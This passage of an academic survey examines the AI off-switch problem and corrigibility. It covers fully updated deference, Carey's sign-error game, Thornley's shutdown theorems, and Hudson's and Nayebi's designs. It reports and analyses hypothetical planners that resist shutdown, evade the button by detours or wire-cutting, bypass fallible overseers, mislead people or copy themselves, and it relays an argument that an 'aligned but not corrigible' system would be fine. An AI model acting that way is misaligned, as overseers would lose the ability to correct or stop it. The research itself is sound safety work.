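Suppose the true utility function was one of the planner's three candidates, the planner learned which one, and it then refused to be switched off because it could do more good by staying on. Defenders of utility uncertainty ask what is wrong with that, since people who pressed the switch would be making a mistake by their own standards. One commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* rejects utility uncertainty for superintelligent systems for other reasons, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. The commenter thinks that if those other difficulties somehow vanished, maximising expected utility would be fine, even though the system would be "aligned but not corrigible" and would prevent people from shutting it down.

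Defenders conclude that the name is misleading and that the problem lies in what the planner learns from. A planner starts with a prior over utility functions and a rule that connects them to human behaviour. If the prior gives the true utility function some probability and the rule is sound, more evidence brings the planner closer to the truth. If either is badly wrong, the planner may settle on the wrong utility function. The defenders add that a planner with mistaken beliefs or a bug in its code would be dangerous under almost any approach to alignment. They concede a practical worry that developers will tend to select systems more for their ability to get things done than for the accuracy of their beliefs.

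Another reply in the same discussion points out that the planner's knowledge needn't be perfect. The planner only has to know enough by the time it stops learning. For example, a household robot that never works out the best cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans the house fairly regularly.

Neth points out that the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying a correct reward function. But if a planner's willingness to defer depends on its prior, designers have to specify a good prior, which is presumably just as hard. I. J. Good's theorem about free information doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that learning is worthwhile as judged by the planner's own beliefs and values, whatever those are.

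Alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the difficulty lies in specifying what the planner learns from, but draws the opposite conclusion. Many researchers doubt that anyone will write down a procedure that arrives at the right values even with unlimited data, and they became interested in correctability because it might make such a procedure unnecessary. The argument about fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility doesn't remove the need for one, because the planner stays correctable only while it is still learning. After that, a good outcome depends on the procedure having been right.

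This seems to me the decisive reply to the claim that a well-aligned planner needs no switch.

People want an off switch in case they have specified the planner's prior badly and haven't noticed. They don't expect it to be useful if the prior is sound.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes a more ordinary kind of correction that engineers also rely on, in which they test a design, find the problems, work out the causes and fix them. It adds that an agent that isn't correctable generally has incentives to interfere with this process. Under Yudkowsky's argument, the interference extends to the learning procedure itself, because a planner will resist changes to its prior for the same reason the coffee-fetcher would resist changes to its destination.

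Christiano still thinks that uncertainty could be useful if the end of learning is a long way off. He reports that Russell, in conversation, hoped cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that people would always have a model of human values good enough that they would be happy with a machine acting on it. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

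He has also suggested another reason to defer, which remains after the planner stops learning. Even a planner with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can tell that she wants to be able to correct it. Suppose Alice's dislike of being bypassed takes 3 points off any booking plan that leaves her out. Reading the records is then worth 15 and asking is worth 17, so a fully informed Rob asks. But a large enough gain on her other preferences would outweigh her wish to be consulted.

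### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander had objected in his essay that assistance games only move the problem up a level, since somebody now has to get the rules for learning preferences right on the first try. Russell replied that guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hopeless, but people can write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct, and nobody would call that merely moving the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences. He thought this was progress towards a system that never needs correcting, but not towards one that accepts correction, because if the programmers left out a line of the rule, the finished system wouldn't let them put it back.

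Russell also objected to the paperclip example, arguing that a planner can become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers gave zero probability to every goal except paperclips in a few colours. He saw no connection to off switches beyond the familiar point that a planner with a fixed goal resists them. He added that if the planner's final goal differed from the true one by only 0.1%, meaning that people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

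That last claim is true, but it measures the difference by the result. Alexander had written that the argument applies just as well to a goal that is 0.1% off, and a goal can be very close to Alice's on paper and still lead to a result she would hate. Suppose Rob has learned everything she cares about in a hotel except quiet. If Rob chooses from a short list, this hardly matters. But if it searches ten thousand hotels for the best combination of price, comfort and location, it may well find one that is cheap because it is above a nightclub.

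Yudkowsky expects this to happen on a much larger scale. He thinks that under any learning rule anyone can now state, the planner will stop looking for evidence while its average utility function is still far from human values, and that maximising this average would destroy everything people care about. The planner stops once it expects to lose more utility by gathering further information than it would gain from having it, which can happen while it is still uncertain.

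Alexander declined to judge between them, but suggested that they disagreed about whether the planner could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct. This describes their disagreement well. Neither offered evidence about how likely that outcome is with a prior that a competent team would write.

### Whether a planner ever finishes updating

In a later discussion under *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a defender of the Bayesian approach argued that a planner which reasons properly never loses the ability to change its mind. People are very sure that the sun rises in the east, but they would change their minds if it failed to do so for a few mornings. Similarly, a planner that saw people run for the off switch in real fear, and couldn't explain this as confusion, should suspect that it had missed something and look for new theories of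 what they want. The defender estimated that this would take about 30 bits of evidence, or odds of a billion to one. In the defender's view, asking for more than this means asking a rational agent to keep deferring to people however unreasonable they become, which is impossible.

An opponent replied that the planner in Yudkowsky's example gave the truth zero probability from the start because of a design error, rather than reasoning its way down to zero, and ordinary updating can't raise a probability from zero. The defender's planner avoids this problem by inventing theories that its designers left out. People do this, and a system capable of scientific research would presumably have to do it too. But how a planner should revise its whole model is not settled, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon list it among the open questions for their version of the assistance game.

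A planner may be able to change its mind and still have no reason to wait. Suppose Rob is 99.9% sure that the room is worth 10 to Alice, and otherwise thinks it is worth −40. Asking her first would save 0.04 points on average, so if asking loses 1 point, Rob books without asking. Rob would still change its mind if Alice objected, but she doesn't get the chance to object.

If she objects, the strength of the evidence depends on how often people object by mistake. Suppose they press the switch one time in a hundred when nothing is wrong. A press is then at most a hundred times likelier when something is wrong, which is less than 7 bits of evidence. A planner that was 99.9% sure of its plan would still be about 91% sure after one press. Reaching 30 bits would take objections from five people whose mistakes were independent, so five colleagues alarmed by the same screen would not be enough.

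The defender is right that a good reasoner stays open to evidence, and this openness is a safeguard against a planner that has made a factual mistake. It gives much less protection when the planner already has an explanation for why people would object even if its plan were right.

Both sides now largely agree that uncertainty alone won't make a planner accept correction forever. They disagree about whether it will have learned the right things by the time it stops, and whether anyone should build a system for which that question matters so much. Clark adds, in *The Veto Variable*, that people disagree about how many real systems have settled goals at all. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon defend uncertainty as necessary for deference, but no longer rely on it for shutdown. They give the instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task, so that no gain in helpfulness can outweigh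 it.

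## The case for a safeguard that does not depend on the planner's model

So far, Rob has been unsure about Alice, but the software that turns its beliefs into decisions has worked as intended. Carey asked what an uncertain planner does when that software contains a mistake.

A planner's model is misspecified when its assumptions rule out the truth or cause the planner to misread evidence. More evidence may not help, because the planner interprets all of it through those same assumptions.

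### A planner with one wrong sign

In Carey's game, a planner chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person it serves, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The variable θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, represents a fact about her preferences that she knows and the planner doesn't. In the hotel example, θ might be 1 if Alice is short of money this month, which would make the expensive hotel a disaster for her. If θ is 0, the expensive hotel is slightly better than the modest one. The person recommends an action, and the planner then takes whichever action it expects to score best.

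In 10% of cases, the programmers type a plus instead of a minus, so the planner scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty planner scores it | 2 | 54 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

The faulty planner is as unsure about θ as a working one. But 2 and 54 are both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, and nothing Alice could tell it about θ would change its choice.

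Suppose she can also order a shutdown after the planner has started on the risky action but before it does any damage. The faulty planner compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, and carries on. Carey's planner assumes that people almost always give the best order and very occasionally give a random one. Under the faulty formula shutting down is never best, so the planner concludes that the order was random. A random order is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the planner doesn't treat it as evidence about θ.

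In 5% of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1. Each loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6, so Alice would do better not to use the planner.

This is a different problem from fully updated deference, because the faulty planner ignores the order on its first day, before it has learned anything about what Alice wants. It also doesn't contradict the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the planner scores outcomes correctly once it knows what Alice wants. Carey chose the numbers to make the point and offers no estimate of how often such errors occur. Tests with people who can afford the hotel would not reveal the sign error, because the faulty planner behaves exactly like a working one when θ is 0.

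Carey adds that a wrong prior or a badly chosen discount rate could cause similar problems. A planner that was uncertain about everything that could matter would avoid these problems, but no computer can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values. Engineers will have to use approximations, and the planner will stay correctable only if those approximations contain no serious mistakes.

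### Repairing the switch

The obvious repair is to hard-code shutdown, so that the planner stops when ordered to, even if it calculates that another action is better. Alice can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the planner starts on the risky one. A working planner takes the safe action, with a payoff of 1, and a faulty planner stops, with a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

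Carey then adds a detour that leads to the same payoff but avoids every state where the planner can receive the order. The faulty planner's model includes the facts that it must obey and that people sometimes give orders at random, so it takes the detour and the game loses money again. The hard-coded rule works perfectly, but it controls only what the planner does when it receives an order, not whether it enters a state where it can receive one.

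Engineers could try to get the planner to shut down by giving it a large reward for doing so. But the working planner would then shut down as well as the faulty one, so nobody would get any use out of either and the game would be worth 0.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward more carefully. In Carey's deliberately naive version, a planner that shuts down at the button receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on from there. When θ is 1, the faulty planner expects 54 at the button, whether or not Alice stops it. If the detour is worth slightly less, say 53.9, the planner stays within reach of the button and Alice can stop it. If the detour is worth 54.1, the planner takes it.

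Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, because the planner might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. The same numbers apply to a planner that could remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, or build a helper without them. Whether the switch works then depends on a tenth-of-a-point difference that no designer controls.

A stricter version sets the reward for shutdown equal to what the planner would expect if it avoided shutdown. The planner is then exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so its goal no longer determines what it does. Designers could let Alice settle every tie, but ties would arise whenever the planner's action affected the chance of a shutdown, so she would end up making most of the decisions. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

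Carey instead wanted a small shutdown module that can override everything else and whose code engineers can verify. The planner should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the planner's reward function, prior or list of possible actions is wrong. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system but did not describe one.

### Looking for errors by obeying first

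A planner might also check its own model before relying on it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers from a series of orders how much a person cares about various features of the outcome. If she makes mistakes, a robot with a correct list of features can eventually serve her better than one that simply obeys.

A robot whose list of features omits something its principal cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features does much less harm, because the robot obeys more than it needs to while it learns but eventually reaches the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

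They also found a way to detect a missing feature. Suppose Rob believes that Alice cares only about price and distance from the station, and she can choose from three hotels: one for 100 euros that is 1 kilometre away, one for 200 euros at 2 kilometres, and one for 300 euros at 3 kilometres. If Alice orders the middle one, no weighting of price and distance explains her choice, because one of the other hotels always scores at least as well. Perhaps she chose it because it is quiet, and Rob did not include noise among the features she cares about.

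Rob begins with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on those preferences. A robot that estimates preferences this way should nearly always agree with a single order. If Rob disagrees noticeably often, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

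The test would catch Carey's sign error if θ were 1 and Alice recommended the safe action, since no value of θ explains that recommendation under the faulty formula. But Carey points out that the planner runs the test with the same model that may be faulty. In his counterexample, a person repeatedly picks a better action over a worse one, but the planner's software treats the two as a single action and always carries out the worse one. The planner predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test, and does the wrong thing indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the planner will ignore shutdown orders permanently. Designers could add a test for whether the software treats different actions as one, but that test would rely on some other part of the model.

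### Why competent planners care about the button

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* shows that planners have reasons to interfere with a shutdown button even without any fault in them. His first theorem concerns a planner that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The planner will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the planner has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

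A planner with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem suggests that useful planners will usually have one. Suppose a planner's job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. Thornley assumes that the planner can rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good, a property called completeness. If it also prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a preference about whether its run ends early.

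The third theorem concerns how much a planner would sacrifice to get the outcome it prefers. A planner that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tonight. A more patient planner would give up more. Much of a planner's usefulness also comes from its patience, so designers face a trade-off.

Designers can therefore be sure that a planner will leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of these conditions. Thornley finds none that designers could clearly make a useful planner violate with the desired effect. Two recent constructions are designed to violate different conditions. One makes the planner completely impatient, and the other makes it care about the button for its own sake.

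### Rewarding the planner as if it could refuse

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes almost any goal and converts it into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. It works as follows.

1. The planner gets a free option to refuse an update. Each action now has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
2. For each action, the planner predicts how well its original goal would do in the long run if it took that action and refused all updates.
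3. It receives this prediction as an immediate reward, whichever version it chooses. It gives no weight to later rewards.
4. It receives a small fixed bonus for choosing the version that accepts updates.

The coffee-fetching planner, with its 10% chance of interruption, can serve as an example. Suppose the bonus is 0.5.

| Action | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
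| Deliver, refuse to stop | 100 | 100 |
| Deliver, accept a stop order | 90 | 100.5 |
| Cut the wire, refuse to stop | 99 | 99 |
| Cut the wire, accept a stop order | 99 | 99.5 |

If the planner couldn't refuse, it would cut the wire, because that scores 99 and accepting scores 90. When it can refuse without penalty, refusing scores 100, so cutting the wire would lose a point. The planner's only remaining reason to resist is the 10-point gap between refusing and accepting. The transformation removes that gap by giving the planner the refusal score either way, and the bonus then makes accepting the better choice. The planner still pursues its task competently because the predictions extend far ahead, even though it maximizes only its next reward.

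The bonus determines whether the planner accepts or refuses an order, even if the planner's predictions are badly wrong, because it uses the same prediction for both options. A planner with Carey's sign error would predict 54 for the risky action and would still accept an order to stop. This is close to what Carey asked for. The safeguard requires the refusal option, the bonus and the definition of a proper order to be right, but it doesn't require the planner's predictions about the task to be right.

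Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, meaning that the planner's best actions would be the same if orders to update it had no effect. The proof covers every goal that doesn't reward avoiding updates for its own sake. The transformed planner also performs as well as the original until the first update order arrives, provided its goal doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. Earlier indifference schemes gave a planner an incentive to make itself falsely expect a huge reward just before shutdown. Hudson's planner receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its own beliefs would come too late to increase that reward.

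Two small simulations support the theory. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. The agent could avoid shutdown by refusing or by first pressing a button that disabled the tile. After training, transformed agents accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, or nearly every time the tile sent the signal. Ordinary agents accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs, as did agents given a small or large reward for accepting. Agents that could not refuse disabled the tile in 62% of runs in one version of the environment and 80% in another, much as Carey's hard-coded planner took the detour.

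In the other simulation, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an order to change their goal. The transformed agents picked fruit normally and accepted the change, while the agents that couldn't refuse avoided the fruit that triggered the order.

Carey's last game is harder for this construction. Hudson acknowledges that the new goal doesn't discourage a planner from blocking orders when doing so leaves its score unchanged, and advises setting up the signalling equipment so that disrupting it lowers the score. The result is worse when blocking raises the score. Suppose the wire would be useful for the delivery, so that cutting it raises the score to 101. The transformed planner cuts it, as it would have done if nobody had ever meant to use the switch. This disables the switch, but the planner still meets the formal definition of corrigibility.

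The planner also needs a real ability to refuse, which cautious engineers would otherwise never install. If training fails to produce the intended goal, the engineers will have given an uncooperative planner an easy way to resist.

A further version covers any helpers that the planner builds. The planner can also refuse updates on their behalf, and it receives a heavy penalty for building a helper that isn't corrigible. This version requires a definition of what counts as building a helper, which Hudson leaves for later work.

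### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi takes the other route in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The planner has five separate objectives, and their weights ensure that success at the task can never make up for a failure of safety. In order of weight, they are:

- **Deference.** The planner scores +1 if it proposes an action and waits, and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off.
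- **Access to the switch.** It loses points for any change it expects to make to the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact.** It loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved. One of these goals is that its own objectives stay as they are.
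- **The task.** This score has a fixed upper and lower limit.

Suppose the weights are 20 for deference, 8 for access to the switch, 7 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. If Rob books without waiting, it loses 40 points on deference and can gain at most 8 + 14 + 5 + 2 = 29 on the rest. So Rob waits, however attractive the booking looks. It waits even when it is certain what Alice wants, because it values waiting itself, not the information in her answer.

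Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for such a planner is to wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible steps, and only then do as well as it can on the task. This result holds for any task score within the limits, so a sign error in that score doesn't affect it. The same error in the deference score would reverse the planner's behaviour. The planner must also predict what its actions will do to the switch, so one with a poor model of the world might break the switch without expecting to. The design still relies on the planner's model, but on much less of it than the off-switch game does.

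For planners that learn their objectives imperfectly, another theorem limits the probability of failure in a single round to a multiple of the errors, which is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, and to planners that copy themselves, as long as each copy inherits the five objectives. But the conditions for many rounds are very demanding in the published version. Let γ be the weight the planner gives to the next round relative to the present one, and S the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task contribution. Each safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). The narrowest margin is smaller than the weight on low impact, while S is more than four times that weight because it also includes three larger ones. The condition can therefore hold only if 1 − γ > 8γ, or γ < 1/9.

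A planner that values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one is far less patient than Thornley thinks useful planners need to be. The limit on failures also loosens quickly, because over five rounds the theorem multiplies its error term by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + 1/γ³ + 1/γ⁴, which is more than 7,000 for such a planner. The design may work well outside these limits, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

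Nayebi proves that a planner can be correctable and still do harm on average, or do good on average without being correctable. To show that this design does good in a single round, he assumes that the human always refuses when she should expect harm, and that switching the planner off at the start would not be harmful on average. He also considers an attacker who rewrites the objectives. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified planner will ever misbehave, but an auditor can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

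*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reaches a similar ranking by a different argument. Suppose a planner gets a reward of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction, and each task it could finish by disobeying is worth 40. The reward outweighs one or two tasks, but not three. Any finite reward fails once enough tasks add up, and an infinite one would make the differences between tasks negligible, so the planner couldn't choose among them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon therefore give shutdown strict priority, and the planner considers tasks only to break a tie. Nayebi's finite weights avoid the problem within a round by limiting the task score. A strict ranking needs no such limit, but it works badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because every drive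 carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this trouble, as long as the surrounding systems can cope when the machine stops.

### A planner that prefers to stop when asked

Thorstad doubts that designers need such elaborate measures. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, he prefers to drop it and does. Thornley's first theorem describes what a planner prefers when nobody has asked it anything, and a planner might well prefer to keep running in general but to stop when asked.

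Thorstad suggests two ways in which a request could change the planner's preference. The request is evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic, particularly if people can express how alarmed they are. It also means that carrying on would defy the request. A planner that cares about respecting people's wishes would mind that, so it would no longer have the indifference to tampering with the button that Thornley's theorem requires.

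The first suggestion repeats the off-switch argument, and Carey's game is a counterexample: the faulty planner receives the request but treats it as a mistake. The second suggestion doesn't require the planner to interpret the request correctly as evidence, and Thornley had already considered something like it. He expects that engineers could train a planner not to block a shutdown button in the ways they had thought of. But a planner could also mislead people about whether to press the button, set up a decoy, get another system to block it, or make copies of itself that don't respond to it. Nobody knows how to tell whether training has produced a general aversion to interfering with the button or only aversions to particular methods. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the planner when it finds an opportunity much better than any it encountered in training.

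Thorstad replies that the argument assumes too much, because designers would need to train this particular aversion only if their planners were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told them to stop. He argues that an AI that doesn't always do what people want could still care about them far more than such a planner would.

Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether anyone has shown that planners will probably resist in a catastrophe, while Thornley asks how engineers could be confident that a planner won't. A weak case for expecting resistance doesn't give engineers that confidence. Thorstad's example also starts after the request has arrived. A planner that always stops when asked may still prefer that nobody asks, just as his dog might learn to eat things out of sight behind a hedge. Thorstad himself requires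 that a planner not prevent requests, but a preference for stopping once asked doesn't ensure that it will meet this requirement.

### What the safeguards cost

Thorstad also argues that some safeguards impose a "safety tax", meaning that they make AI systems perform worse. His example is a training method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues developed from Thornley's later work. The method gives up completeness by training the planner to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so the planner has no reason to prolong its run.

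In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collects coins in a small grid. The run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. The trained agent is neutral about length, so it chooses at random between a short run and a long one, and often leaves a coin behind. It would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off having kept the money. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its own effect on how long it has to work.

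Hudson's construction largely avoids this drawback, since the transformed planner pursues its task as well as the original until an update arrives. In the simulations, it reached its destination in every run in which the proper shutdown tile was inactive. Hudson also criticises Thornley's approach because a planner that ignores how its actions affect the length of its run may base its decisions on what would happen in very unlikely circumstances.

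Nayebi's planner, by contrast, takes up a lot of human time, because it waits for approval before every action. Carey thought this arrangement would defeat the purpose of an autonomous planner, and Milli and colleagues' results suggest a further drawback when the person giving the orders makes mistakes. Alice can easily approve one hotel booking, but if Rob spends a day writing software and asks her about each of several thousand steps, she will probably start to approve them without reading them.

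## How reliable and how well informed the principal must be

The off-switch theorem assumes a perfectly rational person. Alice no longer fits that assumption if she approves thousands of steps without reading them, and nobody else fits it either. People misread proposals, press the wrong button and turn down things they would have enjoyed, and a planner with a decent model of people will predict these mistakes. Whether it still waits for Alice's answer depends on how often it expects her to be wrong and on what information each of them has that the other lacks.

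### A person who makes small mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect Alice as "noisily rational", meaning that she often gets trivial decisions wrong but rarely gets important ones wrong. The probability that she allows a booking worth U to her is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy her decisions are. She allows a booking worth β about 73% of the time and one worth 3β about 95% of the time. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit she might as well toss a coin.

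Suppose Rob's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The paper's second theorem then gives Rob's incentive to defer as

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, meaning that Alice overrules what Rob would have done on its own. If μ is positive, Rob would have booked, so a correction is a refusal. The product Pr(C)|μ| is the loss Rob would expect if corrections were unrelated to the booking's value, as when lightning strikes a machine.

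The term σ²E[π′] is Rob's gain from Alice's corrections depending on the booking's value. The slope π′ is how much her chance of allowing a booking rises with each extra point of value to her, and E[π′] averages that slope over Rob's belief. If she were no more likely to allow good bookings than bad ones, the slope would be zero and Rob would have no reason to wait. The term includes σ² because her judgement is worth more to Rob when he is more uncertain about the booking's value.

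The table shows both terms when μ and σ are 1.

| β | Chance that Alice refuses a booking worth 1 | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.240 | 0.181 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |

Δ reaches zero at exactly β = 0.5, and in general Rob waits only if β is less than σ²/(2|μ|). When μ is positive, Rob thinks a good booking, worth u, is e^(2μu/σ²) times as likely as a bad one, worth −u, while Alice is e^(u/β) times as likely to refuse the bad one as the good one. Her refusals therefore do more good than harm if u/β is larger than 2μu/σ². The u cancels, leaving β < σ²/(2μ), so the same condition holds for every u.

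Halving σ therefore quarters the noise that Rob will tolerate. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, Rob waits for Alice only if she wrongly refuses fewer than 2% of bookings worth half a point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler could hardly understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. Giving such a passenger a prominent off switch would be reckless. An unreliable overseer can also lead a robot to switch itself off without asking. Rob does this when μ is negative, meaning that it expects the action to be harmful, and Alice is too likely to approve the action by mistake.

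The noisily rational model overestimates how reliable people are because it implies that they almost never make mistakes when a lot is at stake. That is realistic for slips of attention, but not for errors such as approving a disastrous plan because of a plausible but wrong forecast of its effects.

### How many mistakes a planner will tolerate

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of noise. It shows that Rob's best move depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Benavoli and colleagues object that this treats an irrational person as one who minimises her own utility, which nobody does. But with only two options, minimising utility is the same as choosing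 the wrong one, so the calculation still holds.

It leads to a simple rule. Let G be the expected gain from the booking, meaning the chance that it is good times its average value when it is. Let L be the expected loss, worked out in the same way for the bad cases. Booking at once is then worth G − L. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the booking is good or bad, waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Waiting beats booking when ε is less than L/(G + L), and beats switching off when ε is less than G/(G + L). Rob therefore waits as long as her error rate stays below

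min(G, L) / (G + L).

| Rob's belief about the booking | G | L | Tolerated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Bell curve, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 | 7% |
| Bell curve, mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Bell curve, mean 1, standard deviation 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

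Neth calculates that in the second case Rob books without asking once Alice's error rate exceeds about 1.2%. In the last row, he asks only if she makes no more than about one mistake in half a million answers. No human overseer is that reliable, so in practice a planner with such a belief will act without consulting one.

The rule depends on the ratio of G to L, not their size. If every value in the hotel example were a million times larger, Rob would still book without asking at an error rate of 1.3%. In a high-stakes case that Neth borrows from Russell, a machine considers a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and slightly unsure whether people's answers reflect what they want, it goes ahead without asking.

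The kind of mistake Alice makes also matters. Suppose she refuses good bookings with probability r and allows bad ones with probability b. Waiting then beats booking when rG is less than (1 − b)L. In the −10 to 90 case, if she never allows a bad booking, Rob has a reason to wait only if sheTurns down at most 1.2% of the good ones. If she never refuses a good booking, he has a reason to wait even if she allows nine out of ten bad ones. A confident planner therefore has a reason to defer to an overseer who approves almost everything and to bypass one who is slightly too careful, although anyone choosing an overseer for safety would want the careful one.

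Asking also takes Alice's time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main off-switch results require human feedback to be free. If asking lowers the payoff by c points, Rob tolerates an error rate of at most (min(G, L) − c)/(G + L). When c is 1, the limit in the −40 to 60 case falls from 31% to 27%. In the −10 to 90 case, Rob would not ask even if Alice were perfect, because her answer could save at most half a point.

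Designers can't easily make Alice's answers more reliable without taking more of her time. Suppose a quick answer takes time worth 0.1 points and is wrong 5% of the time, while a careful one takes time worth 1 point and is wrong 1% of the time. In the −40 to 60 case, the incentive to wait is about 6.6 for the quick answer and 6.7 for the careful one. In the −10 to 90 case, it is negative for both.

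### Hearing an answer and having to obey it

Neth gives several reasons for a planner to expect misleading answers. A microphone might garble "yes" into "no", though engineers can probably fix that. Alice might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. Neth points out that a planner designed to assume people never do these things would have a false model of people and be badly handicapped in many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

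People sometimes appear to make mistakes only because of how they have to answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers someone who has to choose between two options that she can't rank. Alice may be unable to rank a quiet hotel far from the centre against a loud one beside the station. If she has to name one, she may name the quiet hotel on Monday and the loud one on Thursday. Rob will then conclude that her judgement is noisy, which lowers its incentive to defer, although she has made no mistake. The paper notes that developers commonly train language models on forced choices like this, where a person has to say which of two answers is better. It proposes letting people say that they can't choose, and letting the machine represent preferences that leave some options unranked.

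Neth's main point is that wanting to learn Alice's answer is different from being willing to obey it. In the −10 to 90 case with a 2% error rate, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting for a binding answer is worth 39.68, so Rob won't wait. If Rob could instead hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would book even after a "no". It would think there was an 84% chance that she would dislike the room, but the room would be worth −5 on average if she disliked it and 45 if she liked it, or about 2.8 overall. Hearing a non-binding answer is therefore worth 40, the same as booking at once. I. J. Good's theorem holds, since free information hasn't made Rob worse off, but Alice's refusal doesn't change what Rob does.

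An invented numerical example can illustrate Neth's doubt that a planner especially averse to bad outcomes would want to hear the answer. Suppose the room has a 90% chance of being worth 45 and is otherwise worth −5, and Alice's answers are again wrong 2% of the time. A cautious Rob scores a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability.

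Booking at once then scores −5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5. If this cautious Rob asked and heard "no", it would not book. Asking first therefore leads to 45 with probability 0.882, 0 with probability 0.116, and −5 with probability 0.002, which scores −5 + 0.998² × 5 + 0.882² × 45, or about 35.0. Rob prefers to book without asking because it would respect a refusal.

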